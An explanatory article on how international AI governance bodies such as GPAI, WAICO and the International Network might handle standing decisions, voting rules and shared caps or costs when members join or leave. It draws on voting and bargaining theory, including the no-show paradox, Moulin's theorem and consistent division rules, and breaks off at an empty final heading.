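# How multi-party AI governance bodies should adjust their decisions when members join or leave

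## Which bodies decide together about AI, and why does a change of members matter?

A multi-party AI governance body is a group of governments, AI developers or both that makes decisions together under an agreed procedure. Several now exist, including a network of government institutes that test AI models, a forum of competing companies, and a treaty organisation headquartered in Shanghai. Countries and companies join these bodies, and some may leave. Each time, the body has to decide what to do with the decisions it made under its previous membership. Economists, political scientists and international lawyers have studied this problem for committees, clubs and treaties. Very little research covers AI bodies, so most of the evidence comes from those older fields.

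In a hypothetical body of nine governments that decides by simple majority, members vote five to four to require developers to let outside experts test new AI models for dangerous capabilities before release. A year later, one of the five supporters leaves, and the remaining members are split four to four. A new vote on the rule would fail for lack of a majority, but so would a vote to repeal it. Whether the rule still stands therefore depends on whether the body's procedures require a decision to have continuing support or keep it in force until a majority votes to repeal it.

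Now suppose a new government joins and dislikes the testing rule, giving the opponents five of nine votes. If repeal takes a simple majority, they can repeal the rule. If it takes two-thirds, they need six votes and are one short. If it must be unanimous, any one of the four remaining supporters can keep the rule in force indefinitely, even though most members no longer want it.

A departure also affects funding. Suppose the nine had agreed to run a testing laboratory for $9 million a year, paying $1 million each. When the first supporter leaves, the other eight must either pay $1.125 million each or run a smaller laboratory.

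### What a body can adjust

The testing rule in this example is a *standing decision*, meaning one that the body has already made and that is still in force when the membership changes. The *decision rule* is the procedure that turns members' votes or preferences into one outcome. A body could keep the testing rule unchanged and still change the number of votes needed to repeal it. The *division of limits and costs* is separate from both, and covers each member's share of the laboratory bill or, in a body that caps the computing power its members use to train AI models, each member's share of the cap.

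Keeping these apart helps because a sensible answer for one may be a poor answer for another. Developers who have built their release schedules around the testing rule have good reason to want it to stay the same for a while. The laboratory bill is more urgent because somebody has to cover the missing million by the next payment date.

A *member* is a government or developer entitled to take part in the body's decisions. Observers, who may attend and speak but have no vote, are not members. A *majority* means more than half of the votes, and a *two-thirds majority* means at least two votes in favour for every one against. Both definitions are incomplete until it is clear whether the share is measured against the votes cast or the whole membership. If six of nine members turn up and four of them vote yes, a proposal has two-thirds of the votes cast but the support of less than half the membership.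 Under *consensus*, a decision passes if no member formally objects, so each member can block it. Consensus is a little weaker than unanimity, which requires every member to vote yes, because a government that dislikes a proposal can let it through by keeping quiet.

Decision rules vary in other ways too. The legal scholars Eric Posner and Alan Sykes, whose 2014 scheme appears in Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures*, classified bodies by whether each state has one vote or votes are weighted, and by whether there is a single assembly or clusters of similar states must approve a resolution separately. They also considered whether a body uses different rules for different kinds of decision, and whether its decisions are legally binding. For the AI bodies of late 2026, how much a change of members matters depends most on whether decisions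 are binding. A non-binding recommendation can remain in place after half its supporters have left and do little harm.

### The bodies as they stand in late 2026

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science connects the public institutes that test advanced AI models. Governments set it up in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a page from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists its ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

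At a meeting in Seoul in 2026, the Network presented its first guidance document, a set of recommendations for outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable between tests, drawing out a model's full abilities, and keeping proper logs. AISI writes that members will "align" on further practices and mentions no vote. The institutes publish on some open questions under their own names. The Canadian institute has written on what evaluators should disclose, and the French one on what to test first when resources are short. If Kenya left, the guidance would still be online, Kenyan evaluators could still use it, and the other members' obligations would not change. The departure would affect the next document, which one fewer institute would help write.

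The Frontier Model Forum does comparable work among companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, bringing it to six members, though the number may have changed since. Members use it to write up good safety practices, support research and share information about threats. It has no authority over what they build or release.

Governments, companies and civil society organisations signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which came out of a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron of France convened, largely by video link, on 9 November 2026. According to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*, the signing states were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) names Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among seven participating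 companies, whose signature the French presidency announced. The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone joined the meeting, but their countries are not among the six signing states.

The commitments are fairly specific for a declaration. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), developers of advanced models promise to publish what they know about their systems' capabilities and risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate the systems, and create ways to interrupt their operation. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who is responsible for large-scale harm. The signers also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a shared repository. However, Libnanews pointed out that the French presidency's communiqué contains no timetable or system of sanctions.

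Further governments and companies may add their names to the Call. They accept a finished text, so their joining doesn't reopen it and they have no say over what it contains. Membership could still matter indirectly, because the signers intend to base their common framework for evaluations partly on the work of the International Network. Of the six signing states, only Canada and France have their own seats there. Finland and the Netherlands are represented through the European Union, and Bahrain and Norway are not represented at all. A change in the Network's membership could therefore alter the tests that Norway has promised to support, without Norway's involvement.

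The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) is organised more like a permanent institution. Fifteen members launched it in 2020, and in July 2024 it merged with the AI work of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* lists 46 countries and the European Union as current members. GPAI's Plenary meets twice a year to endorse policy outputs, approve the work programme and decide on new members. A Council of ministers and senior figures from business and civil society sets the general direction. The decisions of these two bodies do not oblige any government to change its laws.

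A change of members has a small but real effect on GPAI's decisions, because GPAI admits members by consensus and each new member can block the next applicant. An older version of the OECD page lists 44 countries, without Malta and Saudi Arabia, and those two could join only because no existing member objected. GPAI has still largely avoided quarrels over its founding principles, because an applicant must adhere to the OECD's Recommendation on AI, the most important standing decision, before it gets a vote.

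### A treaty body that is still filling up

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the only one of these five bodies with its own founding treaty, and it best shows how quickly membership can change. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more followed two weeks later. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists Dominica on 30 July and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam on 31 July. By November the count was 38, according to a Chinese foreign ministry briefing that Cao and Sun (2026) reported for the news agency Xinhua in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*.

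WAICO's members are mostly Asian, African and Latin American countries. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists the first 37, which include China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, but not the United States or any member of the European Union. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia are also in GPAI, and Kenya is also in the International Network.

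WAICO's Council makes decisions and its Secretariat carries them out. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, went through the agreement article by article. WAICO's functions under the agreement include matching supply and demand for AI among members, helping them build capacity, and aligning their development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. Magliveras thinks the organisation might one day produce legally binding principles and guidelines. The Chinese government used the much softer phrase "alignment and coordination" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026*, 2026).

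The Council's voting procedure is unusually definite for an AI body. At least two-thirds of all members must be present. The Council first tries for consensus, and if every effort fails, a draft passes with two-thirds of the members present and voting. With 29 members, the smallest valid meeting has 20, and if all 20 vote, 14 votes carry the decision. (Magliveras gives 13, but 13 out of 20 is less than two-thirds.) With 38 members, the smallest valid meeting has 26, and if all 26 vote, 18 votes are needed. Either way, a decision can pass with fewer than half of all members in favour. Abstentions could lower the number further if the Council follows the common practice of not counting abstainers as voting.

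All of these figures depend on the signatories becoming full members, which had not happened by early November 2026. A government signs the agreement to show that it intends to join, but is committed only once it ratifies, usually through its legislature. The agreement enters into force once three states have ratified it, and Cao and Sun reported that China was the first to do so. At that point WAICO had 38 founding members, but its Council could not yet take decisions.

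Magliveras regards the low threshold of three as a danger. In an organisation of three, two members are enough for a valid meeting, and he concludes that a single vote in favour could carry a decision. That seems too pessimistic, because if the second member votes against, the result is one to one, which is not two-thirds. But two governments acting together could decide matters the Council still has to settle. It has to adopt financial regulations and probably rules of procedure, and set each member's annual contribution on a scale whose classes come from the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail.

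If two of the first three members settle all this at an early meeting and the other 35 signatories ratify afterwards, the later members would inherit standing decisions that they had no part in. To change one without consensus, they would need 18 votes at the smallest valid meeting and 26 if every member came and voted, even though two governments had been enough to adopt it. The organisers presumably hope to avoid this by having most signatories ratify at about the same time, as Magliveras notes, though nothing guarantees that they will. This is the reverse of the invented case of the nine governments, because members join instead of one leaving, and it could happen within a year or two.

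### Why the hardest cases are still hypothetical

Even then the stakes would be modest, since WAICO's early decisions would mostly concern budgets and procedure. The five bodies coordinate their members, mostly without binding them. A government that leaves one loses a seat and some influence over future documents, and the remaining members take on no heavier obligations.

The position would be different for a body with power to impose a safety regime, meaning shared limits, tests and reporting duties that reduce the risk from AI. Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), one proposal for such a body, appeared a week after the signing in Shanghai. It argues for a treaty organisation with monitoring powers and authority to harmonise safety standards. The proposed organisation has the same name as the real World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, but the functions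 that Magliveras lists for the real one do not include monitoring.

In a body like that, the departure in the nine-member example would harm the remaining members. Developers in the country that left could release models without waiting for outside tests, while their competitors in the other eight still had to wait. The eight would pay more for the laboratory and get less safety from it, because untested models from the ninth country would reach their citizens. Some of the four remaining supporters might then change their minds, and the four opponents, who had tolerated the rule while it applied to all nine, would have a new argument for repeal. No existing AI body has faced this situation, so any analysis has to draw on the theory of voting and bargaining and on older organisations, such as those for trade, fisheries and arms control, that bound their members and then lost or gained some.

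## Which voting rules treat newcomers and leavers consistently?

Much of voting theory takes the list of voters as fixed. In a smaller branch, researchers apply the same rule before and after a group's membership changes and compare the results. They have proposed two requirements, participation and reinforcement, that suit bodies with voluntary membership. Some rules meet both, but they can overrule a clear majority.

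A voting rule satisfies *participation* if no voter ever gets a worse outcome by voting than by staying away. Let R be the list of all members' rankings of the options, R − i the same list without member i's ranking, and f(R) the option that the rule selects. Participation requires f(R) ≽ᵢ f(R − i) for every list R and every member i, where ≽ᵢ means that i likes the left-hand option at least as much as the right-hand one. Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016) use this definition in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* and regard participation as obviously desirable wherever voting is voluntary. Under a rule that violates it, a government can sometimes get an outcome it prefers by skipping the meeting or never joining.

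The definition assumes that the outcome matters to the voter in the same way whether or not it votes. That fits a member that skips a vote better than a government that quits, because a government that quits may no longer be bound by the decision.

*Reinforcement* is the requirement that if two separate groups choose the same option, the merged group chooses it too. The formal version allows for ties. If g(V) is the set of winning options for group V and g(W) the set for group W, and the two sets overlap, then the merged group's winners must be exactly the options in the overlap. Merlin (2003), in *The axiomatic characterizations of majority voting and scoring rules*, notes that researchers have also called this property separability, elimination and consistency. (It differs from consistency under departure, which concerns whether the members who remain reach the same result when they apply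 the rule again.)

AI bodies sometimes gain a whole group of members at once, as GPAI did through its merger and WAICO did when seven countries signed on the same day. Under reinforcement, such a body can skip a new vote if the newcomers, voting among themselves, would pick the standing decision, because the enlarged body would then pick it too. Reinforcement also limits what a member can gain by leaving. If the remaining members would choose the departing member's favourite option, the full body would already have chosen it, so a member can never get its favourite by leaving if it could not get it by staying.

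### How joining a vote can backfire

Instant-runoff voting fails both requirements. Each member ranks the options, and the rule eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes. Those votes then transfer to each supporter's next remaining choice, and the process repeats until one option is left.

Suppose nine governments must decide who should test new AI models: the developers (a), outside experts (b), or a government laboratory (c). Four governments rank the options a, b, c. Two rank them b, c, a, and three rank them c, a, b. Then two more governments join, and both rank them b, c, a.

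| | Nine members | Eleven members |
|---|---|---|
| First places | a 4, b 2, c 3 | a 4, b 4, c 3 |
| Option that drops out | b | c |
| Final count | c 5, a 4 | a 7, b 4 |
| Winner | c | a |

Before the newcomers joined, their second choice, c, was winning. Because they joined and voted honestly, their last choice, a, won instead. Their votes kept their first choice, b, in the race, so c was eliminated, and c's supporters preferred a to b. The newcomers' preference for c over a never counted because b stayed in until the end.

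The same example in reverse shows that some members can have a reason to leave. The eleven governments have chosen testing by developers, which the four that rank b first rank last. If any two of those four leave and the other nine vote again, the government laboratory wins. The two that left prefer this result, and they get it without any government changing its ranking.

This is the *no-show paradox*, which Peter Fishburn and Steven Brams described in 1983. Even one newcomer can cause it. If only one government had joined, b and c would have tied for last with three votes each, and a tie-break that eliminated c would have produced the same bad result.

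In a separate example, instant-runoff voting breaks reinforcement because two groups that each choose a end up with b when they merge. In a body of eight, three members rank the options a, b, c, two rank them b, a, c, and three rank them c, b, a. Option b drops out, and a beats c by five votes to three. A bloc of five countries, voting separately, also picks a, since three rank the options a, b, c and two rank them b, a, c. When the bloc joins the body, the first count is six for a, four for b and three for c. Option c drops out, its three supporters' votes move to b, and b wins by seven to six.

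### Rules that award points

A *scoring rule* avoids these problems. It awards a fixed number of points for each place in a member's ranking and selects the option with the highest total. The best-known version is the Borda count. With three options, it gives two points for first place, one for second and none for third. Plurality voting is also a scoring rule, with one point for first place and none for any other place.

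Among the nine governments, the Borda count gives 11 points to a and 8 each to b and c. After the two newcomers join, a still has 11, but b has 12 and c has 10, so the winner changes from a, the newcomers' last choice, to b, their first choice.

Participation holds in general because a newcomer who prefers option x to option y gives x at least as many points as y. If x already has more points than y, y cannot overtake it, so the winner cannot change to an option the newcomer likes less. Reinforcement holds because points are added across groups, so an option with the most points in each of two groups also has the most points in the two together.

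In 1973 and 1974 John Smith and Peyton Young proved a striking converse, that essentially no other rules will do. Their theorem covers rules that rank all the options, and Young proved a matching version for rules that only select winners. It uses three conditions besides reinforcement:

- *Anonymity* means that it makes no difference which member casts which vote.
- *Neutrality* means that the rule treats all options alike.
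- *Continuity* means, roughly, that if one option stays ahead of another while the members' preferences shift by smaller and smaller amounts towards some final pattern, it cannot fall behind at that final pattern.

Any rule that meets all four conditions is a scoring rule. Dropping continuity adds only rules that break ties in one set of points by counting a second set. For example, a body could count first places and then use second places to break ties for the lead. That is a sensible procedure for a committee of ten, so losing continuity is hardly a practical concern.

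Merlin points out that the theorem's four conditions don't require a higher place to earn more points. A rule that gave the most points for last place would satisfy all four but badly violate participation. A body therefore needs a further condition, for instance that moving an option up in someone's ranking never hurts it.

Anonymity and neutrality are also more restrictive than they look. A body violates anonymity if it gives its members unequal voting power, whether by weighting their votes or by giving some of them a veto. Neutrality rules out any special treatment of the status quo, such as requiring two-thirds of the votes to repeal a standing decision. Many international organisations deliberately protect existing decisions this way, so Smith and Young's theorem doesn't apply to them.

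Under scoring rules, the option that a majority ranks first can also lose. If three members of a body of five rank the options a, b, c and the other two rank them b, c, a, the Borda count gives 6 points to a and 7 to b, so b wins. Governments that hold a majority and still lose are likely to object, with good reason. Members can also shift the totals by ranking dishonestly or by proposing extra options. Brandt and colleagues note that rules based on head-to-head majorities resist both tactics better than the Borda count.

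### Majority winners and Moulin's theorem

In the example of five members, a is the *Condorcet winner*, the option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. The Marquis de Condorcet argued in the eighteenth century that a group should choose such an option whenever one exists. Sometimes none exists, as with the nine governments. Among them, a beats b by seven votes to two, b beats c by six to three, and c beats a by five to four, so each of the three loses to another.

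A body might reasonably want a rule that satisfies participation and always selects the Condorcet winner when there is one. Hervé Moulin (1988), in *Condorcet's principle implies the no show paradox*, proved that no such rule exists when there are four or more options and at least 25 voters. In these cases, every rule that always selects the Condorcet winner will, for some set of rankings, give some voter a reason to stay away.

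Moulin had shown that the conflict cannot arise with only three options, but nobody knew whether it required as many as 25 voters. This matters because several AI bodies have fewer than 25 members. A later thesis lowered the number to 21, and Brandt and colleagues then found that with four options the conflict begins at exactly 12 voters. For up to 11 voters, a rule exists that satisfies both conditions.

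Maximin and Kemeny's rule, two well-known rules that always select a Condorcet winner when there is one, fail sooner. *Maximin* selects the option whose worst head-to-head result is least bad. *Kemeny's rule* selects the top option in the ranking that agrees as often as possible with members' preferences between pairs of options. Brandt and colleagues also considered rules that may announce a tie or choose by lottery.

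| Rules that respect Condorcet winners, with four options | Participation possible up to | Impossible from |
|---|---|---|
| Kemeny's rule, with any tie-break | 3 voters | 4 voters |
| Maximin, with any tie-break | 6 voters | 7 voters |
| Any rule that selects one winner | 11 voters | 12 voters |
| Any rule that chooses by lottery | 11 voters | 12 voters |
| Rules that allow ties, if voters judge a tie by its worst option | 13 voters | 14 voters |
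| Rules that allow ties, if voters judge a tie by its best option | 16 voters | 17 voters |

### How a computer found the threshold

Brandt and colleagues turned the question into a very large logic puzzle and gave it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. For every possible voting situation, the puzzle has four statements, one for each candidate, such as "a wins here" and "b wins here". One group of conditions requires exactly one of the four to be true. Another requires the Condorcet winner to win wherever there is one. A third links each situation to those that arise when one more voter joins, and requires the new winner to be at least as good for that voter as the old one. An assignment of values that meets every condition is a voting rule with the desired properties, so if no such assignment exists, neither does such a rule.

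The obvious version of the puzzle is far too large. Four options can be ranked in 24 ways, so twelve voters can submit more than 36 quadrillion different lists of rankings. To shrink it, the researchers first considered only rules that depend on the margins in head-to-head votes, because many different lists produce the same margins. Even then, the puzzle for 15 voters had 50 million variables and 2 billion conditions. Their computer took six and a half hours to generate it and 50 minutes to solve it.

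The solver found no solution for 12 voters, which ruled out every rule based on margins but no others. The researchers then extracted a small set of conditions that already contradicted one another. This set used only ten of the 24 rankings, and the same four ballots appeared in every situation. They next searched the full lists of rankings built from those rankings and ballots, this time without assuming that the rule depended on margins. They again found a contradiction, and it was small enough to turn into a proof that a person can check by hand.

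The proof lets voters join and leave. It starts with ten voters: two rank the options a, b, d, c; three rank them b, d, c, a; three c, a, b, d; and two d, c, a, b. There is no Condorcet winner, so the rule may select any of the four. Suppose it selects a or b. (If it selects c or d, the same argument works after swapping a with d and b with c.) Two voters who rank the options a, b, c, d now join. The winner must still be a or b, because otherwise the newcomers would have done better to stay away.

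Suppose the winner among the twelve is a, and two of the voters who rank the options b, d, c, a leave. They like a least, so any change of winner would reward them for leaving, and under participation a must still win. Then a voter who ranks the options a, c, d, b joins. This newcomer likes a best, so a must win again. But among these eleven voters, c beats each of the other options by six votes to five, so the rule should have selected c, a contradiction. If the winner among the twelve is b instead, a similar series of departures and arrivals also ends in a contradiction.

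For 11 voters, the solver did find a rule that satisfies participation, in the form of a look-up table with 1,204,215 rows. Each row gives one possible pattern of head-to-head margins and the winning option. The table matches maximin, a familiar rule that violates participation, in 99.8% of the patterns, so the two rules differ in only a few thousand cases.

The International Network has ten members. If it started ranking four options, it could use the look-up table to satisfy both conditions, and it could keep using the table after admitting an eleventh member. With a twelfth, no rule would satisfy both. Even with ten members, the table would be awkward to use, since no government is likely to accept defeat because of one row in a very large computer file. Brandt and colleagues wanted a shorter description of the rule but had not found one.

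WAICO, with 38 signatories, is well past the threshold. If its Council ever ranked four or more options, it would have to give up either the guarantee to Condorcet winners or the guarantee to voters who take part. Lotteries and ties wouldn't help at that size. The theorem shows only that some set of rankings produces this conflict, not how often it would arise. No one knows whether the conflict begins below 12 voters when there are five options, because five options allow 120 rankings, which makes the search too large.

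Reinforcement is even harder to combine with respect for Condorcet winners. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (Brandt, Dong and Peters, 2024) proves that with only three options, every rule that respects Condorcet winners violates reinforcement once there are eight voters, though some versions of maximin satisfy it with up to seven. The paper also finds that if doubling or tripling the whole electorate must not change the result, versions of maximin are the only such rules that avoid the no-show paradox with three options. A body of ten that usually chooses among three proposals could therefore use maximin to satisfy participation, but a merger might overturn a choice on which both sides agreed.

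### When members disagree along a single line

These impossibility results allow for any combination of rankings, including those where majority preferences form a cycle. Governments' views on AI testing may be more orderly. Their rankings are *single-peaked* if the options run from the loosest requirements to the strictest and each government likes an option less the further it lies from its favourite. Apart from ties, a Condorcet winner then always exists, and it is the favourite of the member in the middle.

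When members' preferences are one-dimensional, every rule that selects the Condorcet winner prevents members from getting an outcome they prefer by staying away. *The No-show Paradox in Single Transferable Vote under One-dimensional Preferences* (Mohsin, 2026) gives a short argument for this. If a wins, at least as many members prefer a to b as prefer b to a. When some of the members who prefer b stay away, a's margin over b grows, so they cannot make b win.

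Instant-runoff voting, which Mohsin calls single transferable vote, has no such protection. Mohsin simulated votes with 3 to 10 options and with 10, 50 or 100 voters, drawing ten batches of 1,000 votes for each setting. The voters' rankings came from four models of one-dimensional disagreement. An exact search then checked each simulated vote for any group of voters who could have obtained a winner they all preferred by staying away.

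| How the simulation drew the rankings | 10 voters, 4 options | 50 voters, 4 options | 100 voters, 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-peaked, each option equally likely to be a voter's favourite | 17.7% | 32.9% | 97.0% |
| Single-peaked, each possible ranking equally likely | 3.3% | 0.1% | 45.0% |
| Voters spread evenly along a line, each preferring nearer options | 15.1% | 35.0% | 97.9% |
| Single-crossing: voters stand in an order, and for any two options their preference switches at most once along it | 2.1% | 4.1% | 20.3% |

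For a body of ten choosing among four options, the paradox was possible in 2% to 18% of votes. A body of 38 lies between the first two columns, where the range is wider, and how often the paradox is possible depends heavily on how many members hold extreme views. With four options, the paradox almost disappears when most voters favour options near the centre (second row).

Voters at the ends of the line cause much of the inconsistency, as the newcomers did in the example of nine governments. Suppose there are five options, from strictest to loosest, and the governments that want the strictest one keep it in the race. The second-strictest then drops out early, and the middle option wins. If some of those governments had not voted, the strictest option would have dropped out first, its remaining supporters would have moved to the second-strictest, and that option might have won.

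A group that could gain by staying away still has to know that it could, but in a further simulation with five options, Mohsin found that rough knowledge can be enough. Three voters who ranked the second option first and the first option second did better by staying away in 14.1% of cases, worse in 1.2%, and the same in the rest. All of these electorates are invented, and nobody has run the same test on votes in an international organisation.

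### Bodies that never rank four options

One objection is that small international bodies seldom ask their members to rank four options. They negotiate a single text and adopt it by consensus, or they vote yes or no.

For a single yes-or-no question, the objection is largely right. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that with two options, simple majority is the only rule that satisfies anonymity and neutrality and always responds in the right direction when a voter changes their mind. It also satisfies participation and reinforcement. So does requiring two-thirds of the votes cast, because an extra yes can only help a proposal and an extra no can only hurt it. Consensus works too, because a newcomer would block a proposal only if it preferred the status quo.

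A quorum can undermine this consistency. With 38 members, WAICO's Council would need 26 present to hold a valid vote. If only 25 attend, they cannot pass a proposal even if they all support it. If one opponent then arrives, the meeting becomes valid and, if the members fail to reach consensus, the proposal passes by 25 to 1, so the opponent would have done better to stay away. Requiring a minimum number of yes votes instead of a minimum attendance would remove the problem.

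A body that votes on only two options at a time may still have three proposals to choose from, so someone has to decide the order of the votes. With the same nine governments and the same rankings, whoever sets that order can produce any of the three outcomes. If the governments first vote between a and b and then put the winner against c, c wins. If they start with b and c, a wins. If they start with a and c, b wins.

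The order of votes can also leave newcomers worse off for joining. Suppose the first vote is between testing by developers (a) and the government laboratory (c), and the winner then faces outside experts (b). The laboratory beats developers by five votes to four, and outside experts then beat the laboratory by six to three. Two governments now join that rank the options b, a, c, so their favourite is already winning. In the first vote they honestly support developers over the laboratory, and developers win by six to five. In the second, developers beat outside experts by seven to four. By joining, the two governments have replaced their first choice with their second, even though the body never asked members to rank the options.

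Maximin would have selected option a both before and after they joined, so joining would not have given them a worse result. Under the agenda, they can still get option b chosen by voting in the first round for option c, which they like least. To do that safely, they need to know how the other nine will vote in the second round.

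## How should shared limits and costs be divided again when the number of members changes?

Some decisions give each member a different share of a total, such as a joint cap on computing power or the cost of inspections, rather than selecting one option for the whole body as a vote does. When the membership changes, these totals have to be divided again.

The new division depends on what the departing member does with its share. It may keep the agreed share and use no more than that, leave the share to the remaining members, or go on using as much of the resource as it likes outside the agreement. Economists have good answers for the first two cases but much less to offer on the third, which is probably the most likely for AI.

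### Dividing a cap of 90 units

Suppose four governments agree that the computing power they use to train AI models must not exceed 90 units a year in total. Their *claims*, meaning the amounts they would use without a cap, are 20, 30, 50 and 80 units. The claims add up to 180, twice the cap. (The example is invented, and none of the five AI bodies described earlier divides a cap like this.)

*Proportional division* gives every member the same fraction of its claim, in this case half. *Equal awards*, which economists call constrained equal awards, gives every member the same amount, except that nobody gets more than it claims. An equal split would give each member 22.5 units, but the smallest claim is only 20, so that member gets 20 and the other three share the remaining 70.

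| | Proportional division | Equal awards |
|---|---|---|
| All four members | 10, 15, 25, 40 | 20, 23.3, 23.3, 23.3 |
| Smallest claimant leaves with its share | 15, 25, 40 | 23.3, 23.3, 23.3 |
| Smallest claimant leaves its share behind | 16.9, 28.1, 45 | 30, 30, 30 |

When the smallest claimant leaves with its share, the other members' shares stay the same under both rules. Under proportional division, 80 units remain for claims of 160, so each remaining member still gets half of its claim. Both rules therefore satisfy *consistency under departure*, which means that the remaining members can apply the same rule again and reach the same result. A body with a consistent rule does not need to reopen the division when a member leaves with its share.

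When the smallest claimant leaves and its share remains available to the others, the other three all gain. This satisfies *population monotonicity*, which requires that when the membership changes and the resources do not, no continuing member gains while another loses. The requirement also covers newcomers. If a fifth government with a claim of 60 joins and the cap stays at 90, proportional division cuts the original four members' shares to 7.5, 11.3, 18.8 and 30, and equal awards gives all five members 18.

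Dagan, Serrano and Volij (1993) showed in *A Noncooperative View of Consistent Bankruptcy Rules* that if a rule is consistent and monotone (roughly, nobody gets less when there is more to divide), the way it divides an amount between two claimants determines how it divides an amount among any number. This makes choosing a rule simpler. If the four governments could not agree on a general formula, they could start by asking what would be fair between two of them. Under proportional division, for example, the two largest claimants get 25 and 40 units, and the rule would divide their combined 65 units the same way if they were the only claimants.

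Since both rules meet both requirements, a body has to choose between them on other grounds. Lahiri (1996), in *Population Monotonicity and the Constrained Equal Awards Solution for Rationing Problems*, derived equal awards from population monotonicity and three other conditions, the most important of which is that no member envies another's share. Proportional division fails that condition because the government that gets 15 units would rather have the largest claimant's 40. Equal awards is also harder to manipulate. If the largest claimant reports a claim of 160 instead of 80, its proportional share rises from 40 to 55.4, but under equal awards it still gets 23.3. This matters a lot when claims are plans for future training runs, which outsiders can hardly check. But equal awards requires the largest claimant to give up 56.7 of its 80 units while the smallest gives up nothing, and the largest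 claimant may be the member whose departure would harm the body most.

Costs work the same way in reverse. If one of the nine governments that share the bill for a testing laboratory leaves but keeps paying until the end of the budget period, the other eight pay what they paid before. If it stops paying at once, the other eight all pay more, by the same amount. The body would violate population monotonicity if it used the departure to reassess everyone's contribution and some governments ended up paying less while others paid more. It might have good reasons to reassess contributions, such as new figures on national income, but it would do better to do so at a separate time, so that no government gains from another's departure.

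### Bargaining over several things at once

These rules divide a single quantity, but an agreement on AI might cover computing power, inspections and funding together, and the members might value them very differently. Bargaining theory handles this by describing each possible agreement as a list of payoffs, one for each member. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) sets out the standard model, which John Nash introduced in 1950. The model consists of the set S of payoff lists that the members can reach by agreeing, and a list d of the payoffs they get if they don't agree. A *bargaining solution* is a rule that selects one list from S.

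Traditional bargaining theory assumed a fixed number of bargainers. Thomson and Lensberg (1989) rewrote much of it for groups whose size can change, and found that the same three solutions still stood out. In the formulas, xᵢ is member i's payoff, dᵢ is its payoff without an agreement, and aᵢ is the most it could get from any agreement that gives every member at least its payoff without an agreement.

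- The *Nash solution* maximises the product of the members' gains, (x₁ − d₁) × (x₂ − d₂) × … × (xₙ − dₙ).
- The *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* gives every member the same fraction t of its best possible gain, so that xᵢ = dᵢ + t(aᵢ − dᵢ), with t as large as possible.
- The *egalitarian solution* gives every member the same gain g, so that xᵢ = dᵢ + g, with g as large as possible.

Dagan and Volij (1993), in *The Bankruptcy Problem*, showed that applying bargaining solutions to the division of an estate among creditors produces several much older division rules. To apply the same approach to the cap, suppose each government's payoff is the number of units it can use, and its payoff without an agreement is zero. The Nash solution then gives 20, 23.3, 23.3 and 23.3, the same as equal awards, because moving a unit from a member with more to a member with less raises the product of their payoffs.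 The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each government half of its best possible gain, which is the proportional division of 10, 15, 25 and 40. The egalitarian solution gives each government 20 and leaves 10 of the 90 units unused, because payoffs must be equal and the smallest claimant can't use more than 20.

### Which solutions are consistent

Driesen (2016) formally defines consistency in *Truncated Leximin solutions*. Suppose a solution F selects the payoff list x for the full group. When the departing members' payoffs are fixed at their levels in x, the payoffs that the remaining members can still reach form a smaller bargaining problem. Consistency requires F to give each remaining member the same payoff in this smaller problem as in x.

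The Nash solution passes. If the remaining members could raise the product of their own gains while the leavers kept theirs, the product for the full group would also have been higher, so x would not have been the maximum. Terje Lensberg proved the harder converse in *Stability and the Nash solution* (1988). Besides consistency, the theorem uses anonymity, in the same sense as for voting rules, and two further conditions:

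- *Pareto optimality* means that no other agreement would make one member better off without making another worse off.
- *Scale invariance* means that the outcome does not depend on the units in which anyone measures a member's payoffs.

Only the Nash solution satisfies all four conditions. In place of consistency, Nash's own proof used the more controversial condition that removing options the group did not choose should never change its choice. *Reconciling Consistency and Continuity* (Thomson, 2020) works with a version of Lensberg's theorem in which the number of possible members is limited, as it is for any real organisation. That version also requires that small changes in the options never cause a jump in the outcome.

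The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution fails because it can change the remaining members' shares even when those who leave take only what they were due. If the two smallest claimants leave with their 10 and 15 units, 65 remain for the governments that claim 50 and 80. The solution caps the larger claim at the 65 units available, so it divides them in the ratio 50 to 65, which gives 28.3 and 36.7 instead of 25 and 40. The government with the larger claim loses 3.3 units. Proportional division avoids this because it keeps using the original claim of 80.

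The egalitarian solution also fails, but less harmfully. If the smallest claimant leaves with its 20 units, the other three can share the remaining 70 and rise from 20 to 23.3 each. *Population Monotonicity, Weak Stability, and the Egalitarian solution* (1989), a chapter of Thomson and Lensberg's book, covers this case with the weaker requirement that any renegotiation among the remaining members leave none of them worse off. It proves that the egalitarian solution is the only one that meets this requirement together with population monotonicity and some standard conditions.

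### Which solutions make everyone share the burden of a newcomer

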